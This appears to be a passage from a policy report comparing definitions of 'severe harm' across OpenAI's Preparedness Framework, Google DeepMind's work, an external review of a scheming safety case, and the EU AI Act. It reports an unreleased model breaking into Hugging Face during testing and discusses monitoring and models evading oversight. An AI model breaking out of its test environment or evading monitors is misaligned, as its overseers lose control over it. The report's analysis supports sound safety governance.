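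OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running automated tests with scores set in advance, and it can add expert testing or laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the model has reached High, the committee judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

The Frontier Model Forum finds the same two stages across the industry. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable deployment threshold" then determines whether the company can release the model with its safeguards in place. Reaching a capability threshold therefore doesn't show how dangerous a particular deployment would be.

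Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar structure, with AI Safety Levels in place of High and Critical. As Kasirzadeh describes it, the company tested for dangerous abilities each time it quadrupled the computation used in training. A model that posed a substantial weapons risk or showed a low-level ability to replicate itself moved to level 3, where stricter security and deployment rules applied.

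### Where deployment context comes in

OpenAI leaves most of the deployment context out of its capability tests. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and gives it the best supporting software available. This makes sense because the aim is to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model if the safeguards failed. The deployment context does affect how much access testers need. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers should fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

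Context matters much more when OpenAI chooses safeguards. For each proposed deployment, it lists the plausible ways severe harm could happen, matches them with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It might argue that only trusted customers will have access, or that the system's permissions prevent it from taking harmful actions. A model with High hacking ability needs protection against malicious users before an external release, and against misalignment (the model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company. If OpenAI later changes the deployment enough, for instance by releasing the weights, it has to repeat the assessment.

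OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also organizes protections by stage, with sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defenses against misuse and misalignment after release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta includes context in the rating itself, rating a model's risk as Moderate, High or Critical by what the model could enable under the proposed release, whether closed, limited or with open weights.

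At its Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never intends to release the model, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might do so from inside the laboratory. Something like this happened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. A capability threshold protects people only if the company estimates capability correctly, and Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

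OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system checks every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires roughly 20% more computation. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach Critical. The company explained that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could make this judgment about ability without estimating how many people such attacks would kill.

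*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects to capability thresholds in general. It argues that these thresholds mainly show that harm is possible, and often neglect contextual and external factors, such as who is likely to attempt an attack. Companies then find it harder to justify or calibrate their safeguards, because the safeguards are not tied to any specific accident or attack.

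The objection applies more to OpenAI's capability tests than to its release decisions. When deciding on a release, the company does consider the deployment, but mainly the forms of access and the safeguards that it controls. If the grid tool from earlier sections mistakenly blacked out a city during a heatwave and 3,000 people died, the outcome would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the accident would fall outside all three tracked areas, because the tool wasn't making a weapon, hacking anything or improving itself.

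OpenAI also never specifies how unlikely severe harm must be before the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. Suppose one set of safeguards reduces the chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people to one in 1,000 per year, and another reduces it to one in a million. The first leaves 2 expected deaths a year and the second leaves 0.002, yet OpenAI could call either risk sufficiently minimized. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that otherwise found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor, criticized the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance and so not amounting to much of a commitment.

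Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI found this gap throughout the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which the researchers think should state both a probability and a severity. They point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, which makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to check. But they graded only what companies had written down, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

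### Kasirzadeh's objections, and how far later policies answer them

In 2024, when the companies' frameworks were new, Kasirzadeh raised six problems with Anthropic's first policy, three of which concern the definition of catastrophe.

The definition considered each model separately, but an attacker might combine several models that had each passed their safety tests, and many AI systems together might do catastrophic harm that no single one could. OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with part of this, since the company tests models together with supporting software, and its Critical level for hacking refers to a "tool-augmented" model. But that doesn't cover two companies' models working together.

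OpenAI does take other companies' models into account, but mainly as a baseline for its own. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, as long as it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such comparisons can lead to "risk creep". If ten companies each release a model that adds a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, each can call its own contribution small, yet the combined chance is about one in 100. So Kasirzadeh's point about combined models still mostly holds.

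Kasirzadeh also argued that "directly caused" was too narrow, because advanced AI might set off an arms race that ends in war, or spread misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions. OpenAI's definition doesn't require direct causation, and its governance framework uses the state laws' broader test of material contribution. But the Preparedness Framework excludes most slow and indirect harms in practice, because it tracks only those that are immediate or beyond remedy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Arms races could still be catastrophic, even though it is reasonable to leave them out of a testing policy because no tester could measure how much one model contributes to them.

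Finally, Kasirzadeh objected that nobody had justified the numbers, asking why the threshold should be thousands of deaths and not 10,000 or 100,000, and who has the authority to put a value on human life. Kasirzadeh proposed that international working groups settle the justification, and worried that a company could argue for a higher figure to place its model in a lower risk class. OpenAI's only stated reason is that a high threshold ensures the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. Like the California committee's remark about "only the most dire situations", this explains why the threshold is high but would support a threshold of 500 deaths as well as one of 5,000.

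The worry about manipulation seems less pressing, at least for OpenAI, because the company calculates little from the number. If it changed "thousands" to "tens of thousands", its capability thresholds for biology, hacking and self-improvement could stay the same. A company that wanted looser rules would gain more by rewriting those thresholds or by deciding that weaker safeguards were sufficient.

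## Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" and its outside review

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also plans its safety work around "severe harm", but it has deliberately not set a numerical threshold for the phrase. In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues described the company's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which defines severe harms only as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A year later, six outside reviewers tried to check a safety claim that used the phrase and found they had to choose a threshold themselves.

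### Why Shah and colleagues left the line open

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favor what they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages, monitors it, collects incident reports, and adds safeguards against the problems that occur. They think rules written too early often backfire, and cite airline deregulation, which they say brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But this approach can't work for a harm too large to allow even once. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that nuclear weapons might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule that out by theoretical analysis.

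A severe harm, then, is roughly one too damaging for us to learn about by letting it happen. Harms that already happen regularly are not severe, so a self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes too. Existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity, do qualify. Shah and colleagues write that whether anything in between is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", and they leave that to society, guided by its tolerance for risk and its idea of harm.

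This leaves a very wide gap, which includes both California's 51 casualties and OpenAI's thousands. The lower end is also imprecise, because how regularly a harm happens depends on how one describes it. Floods and earthquakes that kill 200 people happen somewhere in the world in most years, so if the harm is "200 deaths in one disaster", it is regular, and an AI system that caused such a disaster would not have done severe harm. The same harm is not regular if it is described as "200 deaths in a disaster caused by AI". Shah and colleagues seem to favor the broader description, since they treat the self-driving car crash as ordinary no matter who or what was driving.

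The test could also give odd results. A type of cyberattack that cost $5 billion would stop counting as severe once it happened every year. Shah and colleagues probably meant the car crash only as a rough marker. It reflects the sensible idea that frequent harms supply the evidence people need to prevent them, but that idea doesn't help much with classifying a new kind of event.

How high the threshold for severe harm is set also matters to Google DeepMind's own plan. The company divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from the interaction of many people or systems), and concentrates on the first two. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't realize that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. This agent is similar to the grid tool in earlier sections. The company sets mistakes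 aside because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work similarly for AI, though it concedes that this is partly because severe harm is "a very high bar".

The threshold for severe harm therefore affects whether the grid agent deserves attention. If the threshold is 50 deaths, a blackout during a heatwave could well qualify, and mistakes look much harder to set aside, whereas hardly any blackout would qualify at a million deaths. Shah and colleagues need a large figure for their argument, though not an exact one.

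### A claim with two blanks and an undefined term

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published a safety case about scheming, or covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend. Their main claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", and they meant this to cover misaligned models too. They argued that a model would need certain abilities to get around human oversight, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have them to the necessary degree.

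X and Y are blanks to fill in for each model and deployment, but the phrase "severe harm" stays the same, so it presumably means the same thing every time. This wording fits the idea that a definition of catastrophe can stay fixed while the assessment changes with the deployment. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers also traditionally tie a safety case to one use and setting.

But a fixed term still needs a definition, because showing that a model could not contribute to 51 deaths is much harder than showing that it could not contribute to a million. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell which of these claims Phuong and colleagues were making, or how much evidence that claim would need.

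The claim is also unclear about likelihood. "Could not" seems to mean a probability of zero, but the abstract says the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. The second wording is more plausible, but it allows a small probability, which Phuong and colleagues did not quantify.

### Why the reviewers needed a definition

Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the meaning of the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the analysis they found missing may therefore exist inside the company.

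The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it purely as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than Phuong and colleagues intended. They praised it as unusually explicit for a public safety argument about a frontier model and described its gaps as typical of the field.

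Barrett and colleagues write that nobody can conduct an external review unless the developer has fully defined the property it claims for the system. Reviewers try to disprove a safety claim by looking for ways the system could do the harm in question. A plausible way for a model to cause an outage costing $300 million would disprove the claim if severe harm starts at $100 million, but not if it starts at $1 billion.

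Reviewers also need to know how large the harm could be to decide how much evidence to demand. Engineers expect far more rigorous testing of a system that could kill someone than of one that could only cause a minor inconvenience.

Shah and colleagues argued that society should decide what counts as severe harm. Barrett and colleagues replied that society has reached no consensus, and that until it does, Google DeepMind has to make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers.

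### The line the reviewers adopted

The reviewers took their definition from New York's RAISE Act and a scale from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a British agency that advises organizations on security. They report that the scale's "severe" level covers 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or billions of pounds of economic impact from a single incident.

They then worded their own line in two slightly different ways.

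| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| NPSA scale, "severe" level | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds of economic impact |
| Barrett and colleagues, main text | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Losses above $1 billion |
| Barrett and colleagues, appendix | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than one billion of economic impact, with no currency given |

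The main text's range stops at 1,000 deaths, so, read literally, it would not count an event with 5,000 deaths as severe on its death toll. The reviewers can't have meant that. The upper limit presumably comes from the British scale, where it would make sense if a higher level covered larger disasters. The appendix avoids the problem by giving only a minimum. "Economic impact" also seems broader than "losses", since it more clearly includes lost business. These differences don't affect the review's conclusions, but a court applying the definition would need to know which version was correct.

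The reviewers' threshold for harm to people is harder to meet than the RAISE Act's. The poisoning from earlier sections, which killed 60 people, would meet the RAISE Act's threshold, as would an explosion that seriously injured 300 people and killed nobody. Neither would meet the reviewers' threshold. The reviewers don't explain why they used the British figure for deaths rather than the American one.

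The reviewers gave two examples to show that severe harm can happen without anyone being unusually good at evading oversight. One was the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, which they say cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital, when faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half that amount, so only the first example supports their point.

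NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023), which covers risks from an organization's own staff, treats severity quite differently. It recommends scoring an event's impact from 1 to 5 on factors "meaningful to the organisation", including deaths and injuries, financial loss, reputational damage and the time needed to resume business. On such a scale, a $5 million loss might score 5 at a small company and 1 at Google.

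This definition of severity does change with the setting, and it makes sense for an organization deciding which of its own risks to deal with first. It works less well as a public definition of catastrophe, because outsiders don't suffer less when the company that harms them is large. NPSA's *Protective Security Risk Management* partly allows for this by suggesting that organizations consider harm to third parties as well as to themselves. The reviewers were probably right to use the fixed figures, since they were assessing a claim about harm to the public.

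### What "the model" includes

The reviewers knew from the threshold which outcomes to look for, but they couldn't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause them because they didn't know exactly what system the claim covered.

Phuong and colleagues mostly treated the system as a language model that takes a prompt and produces an output, which people then check. A company that uses a model for real work usually adds software that lets it act in many steps, a memory of earlier sessions, and tools for running code or reaching other systems. Barrett and colleagues diagrammed such a system with eleven components. Two are human roles, one for assigning the work and one for reviewing it. The others include the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the language model, the access controls, the gateway to tools, the monitors and the emergency procedures. According to the outside reviewers, Google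 DeepMind had tested only the language model.

The other components can give the system abilities that the language model lacks. A model that has no information about a company's network could get some from a document in its prompt or from notes it saved in an earlier session. A careless employee might also give it a password it could not have obtained by itself.

In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of systems close to live services. A colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The new settings cause a chain of failures in Google Cloud under ordinary traffic, and payment processors, airlines and hospitals lose service. The assistant only needs to be able to write code, and it need not be misaligned.

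A company might give each copy of a model only the permissions its task requires, but if many copies could communicate, their combined access might approach that of a network administrator. The safety case does not specify how many copies would run.

Google DeepMind's researchers accept much of this in general terms. Shah and colleagues write that tools create new risks, that large deployments are harder to oversee, and that controls on access to tools matter more for agents than for chatbots. So they and the reviewers seem to agree that an assessment has to consider the whole system, but they disagree about whether this safety case did so.

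The claim also leaves unclear which causes of harm it covers. The body of the safety case mostly concerns severe harm through scheming, but the main claim has no such limit. Read literally, it would also cover harm caused by a criminal who misused the model or an engineer who made an honest mistake with it. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim needs evidence about the oversight as well as the model, and the reviewers found little.

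### One laboratory or all of Google

Phuong and colleagues describe the deployment as "internal", which could mean that only researchers at Google DeepMind use the model, or that staff across Google do. The reviewers put Google's workforce at about 185,000 people. They note that Chrome and Android have about 3.8 billion users each, and the company runs a major cloud service and a fleet of self-driving cars. They compare all this to critical national infrastructure for the whole world.

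Whether a model's error crosses the reviewers' line can depend on what the model has access to, even under the same definition of severe harm. In a hypothetical case, an error by a model that could reach only one research project might waste $50 million of computing time, far below the line. If the same model could change Chrome's code, a fault that cost 1% of users $30 each would total about $1.1 billion, which is above the line.

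The narrower meaning does not rule out the larger harm either. Barrett and colleagues note that security barriers between Google DeepMind and the rest of Google may be weaker than those between Google and the internet. A model used only within the laboratory might therefore still reach systems that serve billions of people. A reviewer would need a map of the company's internal permissions, not just a count of employees, to settle this.

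The deployment may also change while the safety case is in force. Phuong and colleagues extended their conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. If staff added tools or users during that time, the conclusion might no longer apply.

All this supports pairing a fixed definition with an assessment that depends on the deployment. The reviewers chose their threshold without knowing whether "internal" meant one laboratory or the whole company, and nothing they later found about the deployment gave them a reason to change it. To decide how rigorous the safety case should be, they borrowed a method from the car industry that considers a harm's severity, people's exposure to it and how well anyone could control it. Only severity is relevant to the threshold. Exposure and control depend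 on the deployment, and those were the two the reviewers had trouble rating.

The review is only a limited test of using one threshold for every deployment, because the reviewers applied their threshold to one claim and didn't try it on a second, very different deployment. Most of their complaints would be just as strong if severe harm started at 50 deaths or at 1,000. The complaints depend on having some threshold, but the review gives little reason to prefer the one the reviewers chose.

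### The case for leaving the number out

There is a good case for Google DeepMind leaving "severe harm" undefined. A company that sets its own threshold has some influence over what others will hold it responsible for, which is close to Kasirzadeh's worry about Anthropic's first policy. Declining to set one at least avoids this. Shah and colleagues also had less to borrow from than the reviewers did a year later, because California had not yet enacted its figures when they published their approach in April 2025.

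Governments also leave such phrases undefined. The British definition of critical national infrastructure, reproduced in NPSA's *Critical National Infrastructure*, includes services whose failure could cause "significant loss of life or casualties". It doesn't specify a number, but officials can presumably apply it without one.

A numerical threshold can also fail to reflect the reason for treating some harms differently. Under a threshold of 50 deaths, a factory fire that killed 60 people and is now out would be catastrophic, but an engineered virus that has killed 40 and is still spreading would not yet be. Shah and colleagues' approach handles this better because it depends on whether people can safely wait and learn from the harm. They can with fires, but perhaps not with a new virus. A definition based on foreseeable deaths, like California's, would also cover the virus, but it would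 still treat the fire as the same kind of problem.

The exact threshold for severe harm hardly matters for much of what Shah and colleagues propose. A company would want the access controls, monitoring and better training methods they recommend whether severe harm started at 50 deaths or 5,000. A model too weak to do serious damage of any kind could not cause severe harm under any reasonable threshold.

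These are good reasons for a company not to set society's threshold, but weaker reasons for making a safety claim without a threshold. Google DeepMind could state which outcomes a particular safety case covers and still leave society to decide which are acceptable. Shah and colleagues seem to blur this difference when they appeal to society's "collective risk tolerance." The reviewers did not need to know how much risk people would tolerate in order to recognize the harm.

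The point about weak models is also unlikely to hold for long. Shah and colleagues expect that arguments from a model's inability to cause severe harm may soon stop applying. A company will then have to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and both the size of the harm and its probability will matter.

Waiting for society to agree could take a very long time, partly because governments use different figures for different purposes and revise them. Britain rated cyberattacks on infrastructure a "minor" risk in its 2020 National Risk Register, a public list of the country's main risks, and raised them to "moderate", or 3 out of 5, in 2023, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, list a cyberattack on critical national infrastructure among the possible severe harms. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National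 Risk Register* (2026), officials raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5, or "catastrophic", after further analysis. They also rated a national power outage as catastrophic but unlikely, so an outcome evidently doesn't have to be likely for them to call it a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind could have used a published scale, as the reviewers did, and claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause an event with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. People who thought the threshold should be 50 deaths could still have disagreed, but they would have known that the safety case did not cover an event that killed 60 people.

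## The European Union's test of reach instead of a number

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the worst dangers of general-purpose AI models and defines it without any number of deaths or amount of money. Under the definition in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's list of terms, a systemic risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means through the companies that build products on a model and on to their customers.

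High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. In a Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model that could help someone poison 60 people might therefore have high-impact capabilities in 2026 but not in 2030, even if its abilities stayed the same.

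The Act doesn't define "significant", but it defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to *Recital 110* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the Act's explanatory passages, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. But a model can pose a systemic risk without wide reach, because the definition treats reach and foreseeable harm as alternatives. A model with 50 users could do so if one of them could use it to make a biological weapon.

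### How a model gets the label

A model can qualify under the Act in two ways, according to activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 51*. Technical evaluations can show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount in the American state laws. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

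The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business users and end users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools the model can use. In its answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Annex XIII, which contains the full list, also sets a number for reach. In the version adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

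The Act has exact figures for computation and business users but none for harm. It also makes a model's legal status depend partly on how widely the model is used. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the amount that triggers the presumption, and launches it with 400 business customers. Two years later, the model has 40,000. Its weights are the same, but the Commission could now designate it as having systemic risk. Designation isn't automatic, because the Commission has to weigh all the criteria together.

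It seems much harder for a model to lose the label by having few users. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the computation presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk. Having few users is not a ground for contesting it. That makes sense for a model that hasn't launched, because it has no users yet and might soon have millions.

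How a provider releases a model makes little difference at this stage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can place a model on the market through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a finished application. Internal use can also count if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others or if it affects people's rights.

### The same 60 deaths from two models

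Suppose two models are equally capable and each took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. One has 40 million users in the EU, including 30,000 registered businesses. The other has 20,000 users, including 100 businesses. Every user of either model has a one-in-2-billion chance per year of using it in a poisoning that kills 60 people.

| | Widely used model | Rarely used model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the poisoning happens | 60 | 60 |
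| Under a fixed line of 50 deaths | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Chance of a poisoning per year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1.2 | 0.0006 |
| Under the AI Act | The Commission could designate the model because of its reach | Designation is unlikely unless the model's capabilities justify it |

A fixed line classifies the poisoning the same way whichever model is involved. The EU test classifies models instead of events, and it could well classify these two differently because the widely used one is 2,000 times as likely to be involved in such an event in a given year. Both results are reasonable. The deaths are just as serious when few people use the model, but a regulator with limited staff has good reason to look at the popular model first.

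If each model had taken 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the Act would presume that both had high-impact capabilities. It would then no longer classify them differently because of their number of users, though that number would still affect how large a risk each provider found when assessing its model.

The EU test has a clearer advantage for harm that accumulates, such as the small fraud losses among a chat service's users described in an earlier section. Under the AI Act, the Commission could treat the fraud as part of a popular model's significant impact without first deciding how many losses belong to one incident. It would still have to show that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, which might be difficult if criminals could run the same scam with an older model.

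### One death is enough for a serious incident

The Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for harm that has already happened. European Commission's copy of Article 3 defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
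- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to qualify under the Act, whether it results from a mistake or an attack. The heatwave blackout that SB 53 probably leaves out would therefore qualify. Each of the 60 thefts of $20 million presumably would too, though the Act doesn't specify how much property damage is serious.

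Providers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadlines. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
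|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

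These deadlines don't follow the size of the harm. A provider must report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody sooner than a poisoning that killed 60 people, perhaps because the authorities can still do something about the weights. The Code also goes beyond the Act by including cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3 doesn't list. The blackout is harder to classify. If the power came back after a day, the disruption was arguably not irreversible, and the provider would have ten days to report the deaths instead of two to report the outage.

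If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider can put them in one report. This saves paperwork but doesn't affect whether they count, so the definition of "one incident" matters much less than it does in California.

The reporting duty does depend on the model's status, however. The provider of the rarely used model in the last example would have no duty under these rules to report the 60 deaths, because the model doesn't have systemic risk. Article 73 of the Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which might cover some such cases. The Commission has drafted guidance on that duty, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the draft doesn't address reports by providers of models with systemic risk.

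### Risk tiers that each provider sets

Before launching a model, a company that follows the European Commission's Code must identify the model's systemic risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behavior or beliefs. It must also look for others, and the Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure.

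For each risk, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. OpenAI's High and Critical levels have roughly this form. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four, the provider can use other criteria.

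The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to decide which risks are acceptable, and why that method works. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. If it can't show that the risks are acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before going ahead.

This is a stronger commitment than anything in SB 53, but the Code, like that law, sets no limit of its own on how much risk is acceptable. The main protection against very loose tiers is that a reckless company would need to justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

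The Code is just as flexible about how providers express a risk. They must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can use a single word such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages and a range of euros. If one company rated its cyberattack risk "moderate" and another estimated a 1% to 2% yearly chance of €500 million to €2 billion in damage, those statements wouldn't show which model was more dangerous.

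### Deployment context in the Code

The European Commission's Code applies to models and not to the finished AI systems that contain them, but it addresses deployment at almost every step. Its possible sources of risk include a model's access to tools and physical systems, the provider's release strategy, the amount of human oversight, the number of users, and the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect, which could cover a city whose hospitals have no working generators.

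Testing must also reflect deployment. The provider must test the model with software and tools equivalent to those it expects users to have, based on plans for the model and known uses of similar models. This requirement addresses part of the outside reviewers' complaint about Google DeepMind's safety case. Safeguards must also suit the way the provider releases the model.

A provider must also revise its assessment and update its report to the AI Office if a material change in how people use the model, or in the systems that contain it, undermines the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the provider makes the change itself, such as by adding a tool, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It generally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, even without such a change.

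In the grid tool example from earlier sections, a provider that knew power companies were connecting its model to control systems would have to test the model with that kind of access. If the first such connection came after launch, the provider would probably have to reassess the model. A provider that didn't know about the connections would do neither. The Code can't fully solve this problem because it refers to integrations "known to the Signatory", but it does require the provider to monitor the model after launch and to explain its assumptions about how customers will use it.

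The Code could require all of this and also set a magnitude threshold of 50 deaths.

### Predictability and comparison

Companies can predict fairly well whether the AI Act's computation presumption applies to them, since they know roughly how much computation they used. It is much harder for them to predict whether the Commission will designate their models, or which effects it will consider significant. A developer in California, by contrast, can check a scenario against two numbers.

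The lack of a number also makes it hard to compare providers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk makes the debate more precise and forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It suggests classifying AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with specific safeguards for each. A regulator could apply the same tiers to every company.

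The Act covers harms that a count of deaths or euros would miss, and this is the best argument against a number. An AI system that manipulated voters in a national election might kill nobody and damage no property, yet few people would call its impact insignificant. Such harms justify keeping a broader test alongside a number, but poisonings and blackouts should still have a number. The EU could keep its reach test for deciding which models to supervise, and require every provider to report the chance of an event above the same few levels of harm.

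The AI Office can compare companies better than the public can. Under the Code, it gets each company's full safety framework and, apart from redactions that national security laws require, the full report on each model. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could work out a common standard from these reports, but companies wouldn't know what it was until the office published it or used it against one of them.

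The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch, and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety requests.

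So far, the European Commission's guidance is mostly about procedure. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company should oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risk. A company could follow all of that advice and still not know whether a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 60 deaths was acceptable.

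## Scales with several levels of harm

The AI Office would have to define a few levels of harm before every company could report against them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines six. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace how an accident could happen and estimate its probability and consequences. For each way an AI system might cause harm, assessors rate the severity of the outcome on the scale below and estimate its likelihood separately. The damage per death is calculated from the two columns before it.

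| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Damage per death | Geopolitical effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | Small trade sanctions | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | Border skirmishes | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | Regional conflict with limited warfare | Hurricane Katrina |
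| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | Major power conflict in a strategic region | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | A large-scale invasion or conventional war | World War II |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | Nuclear war between major powers | World War III |

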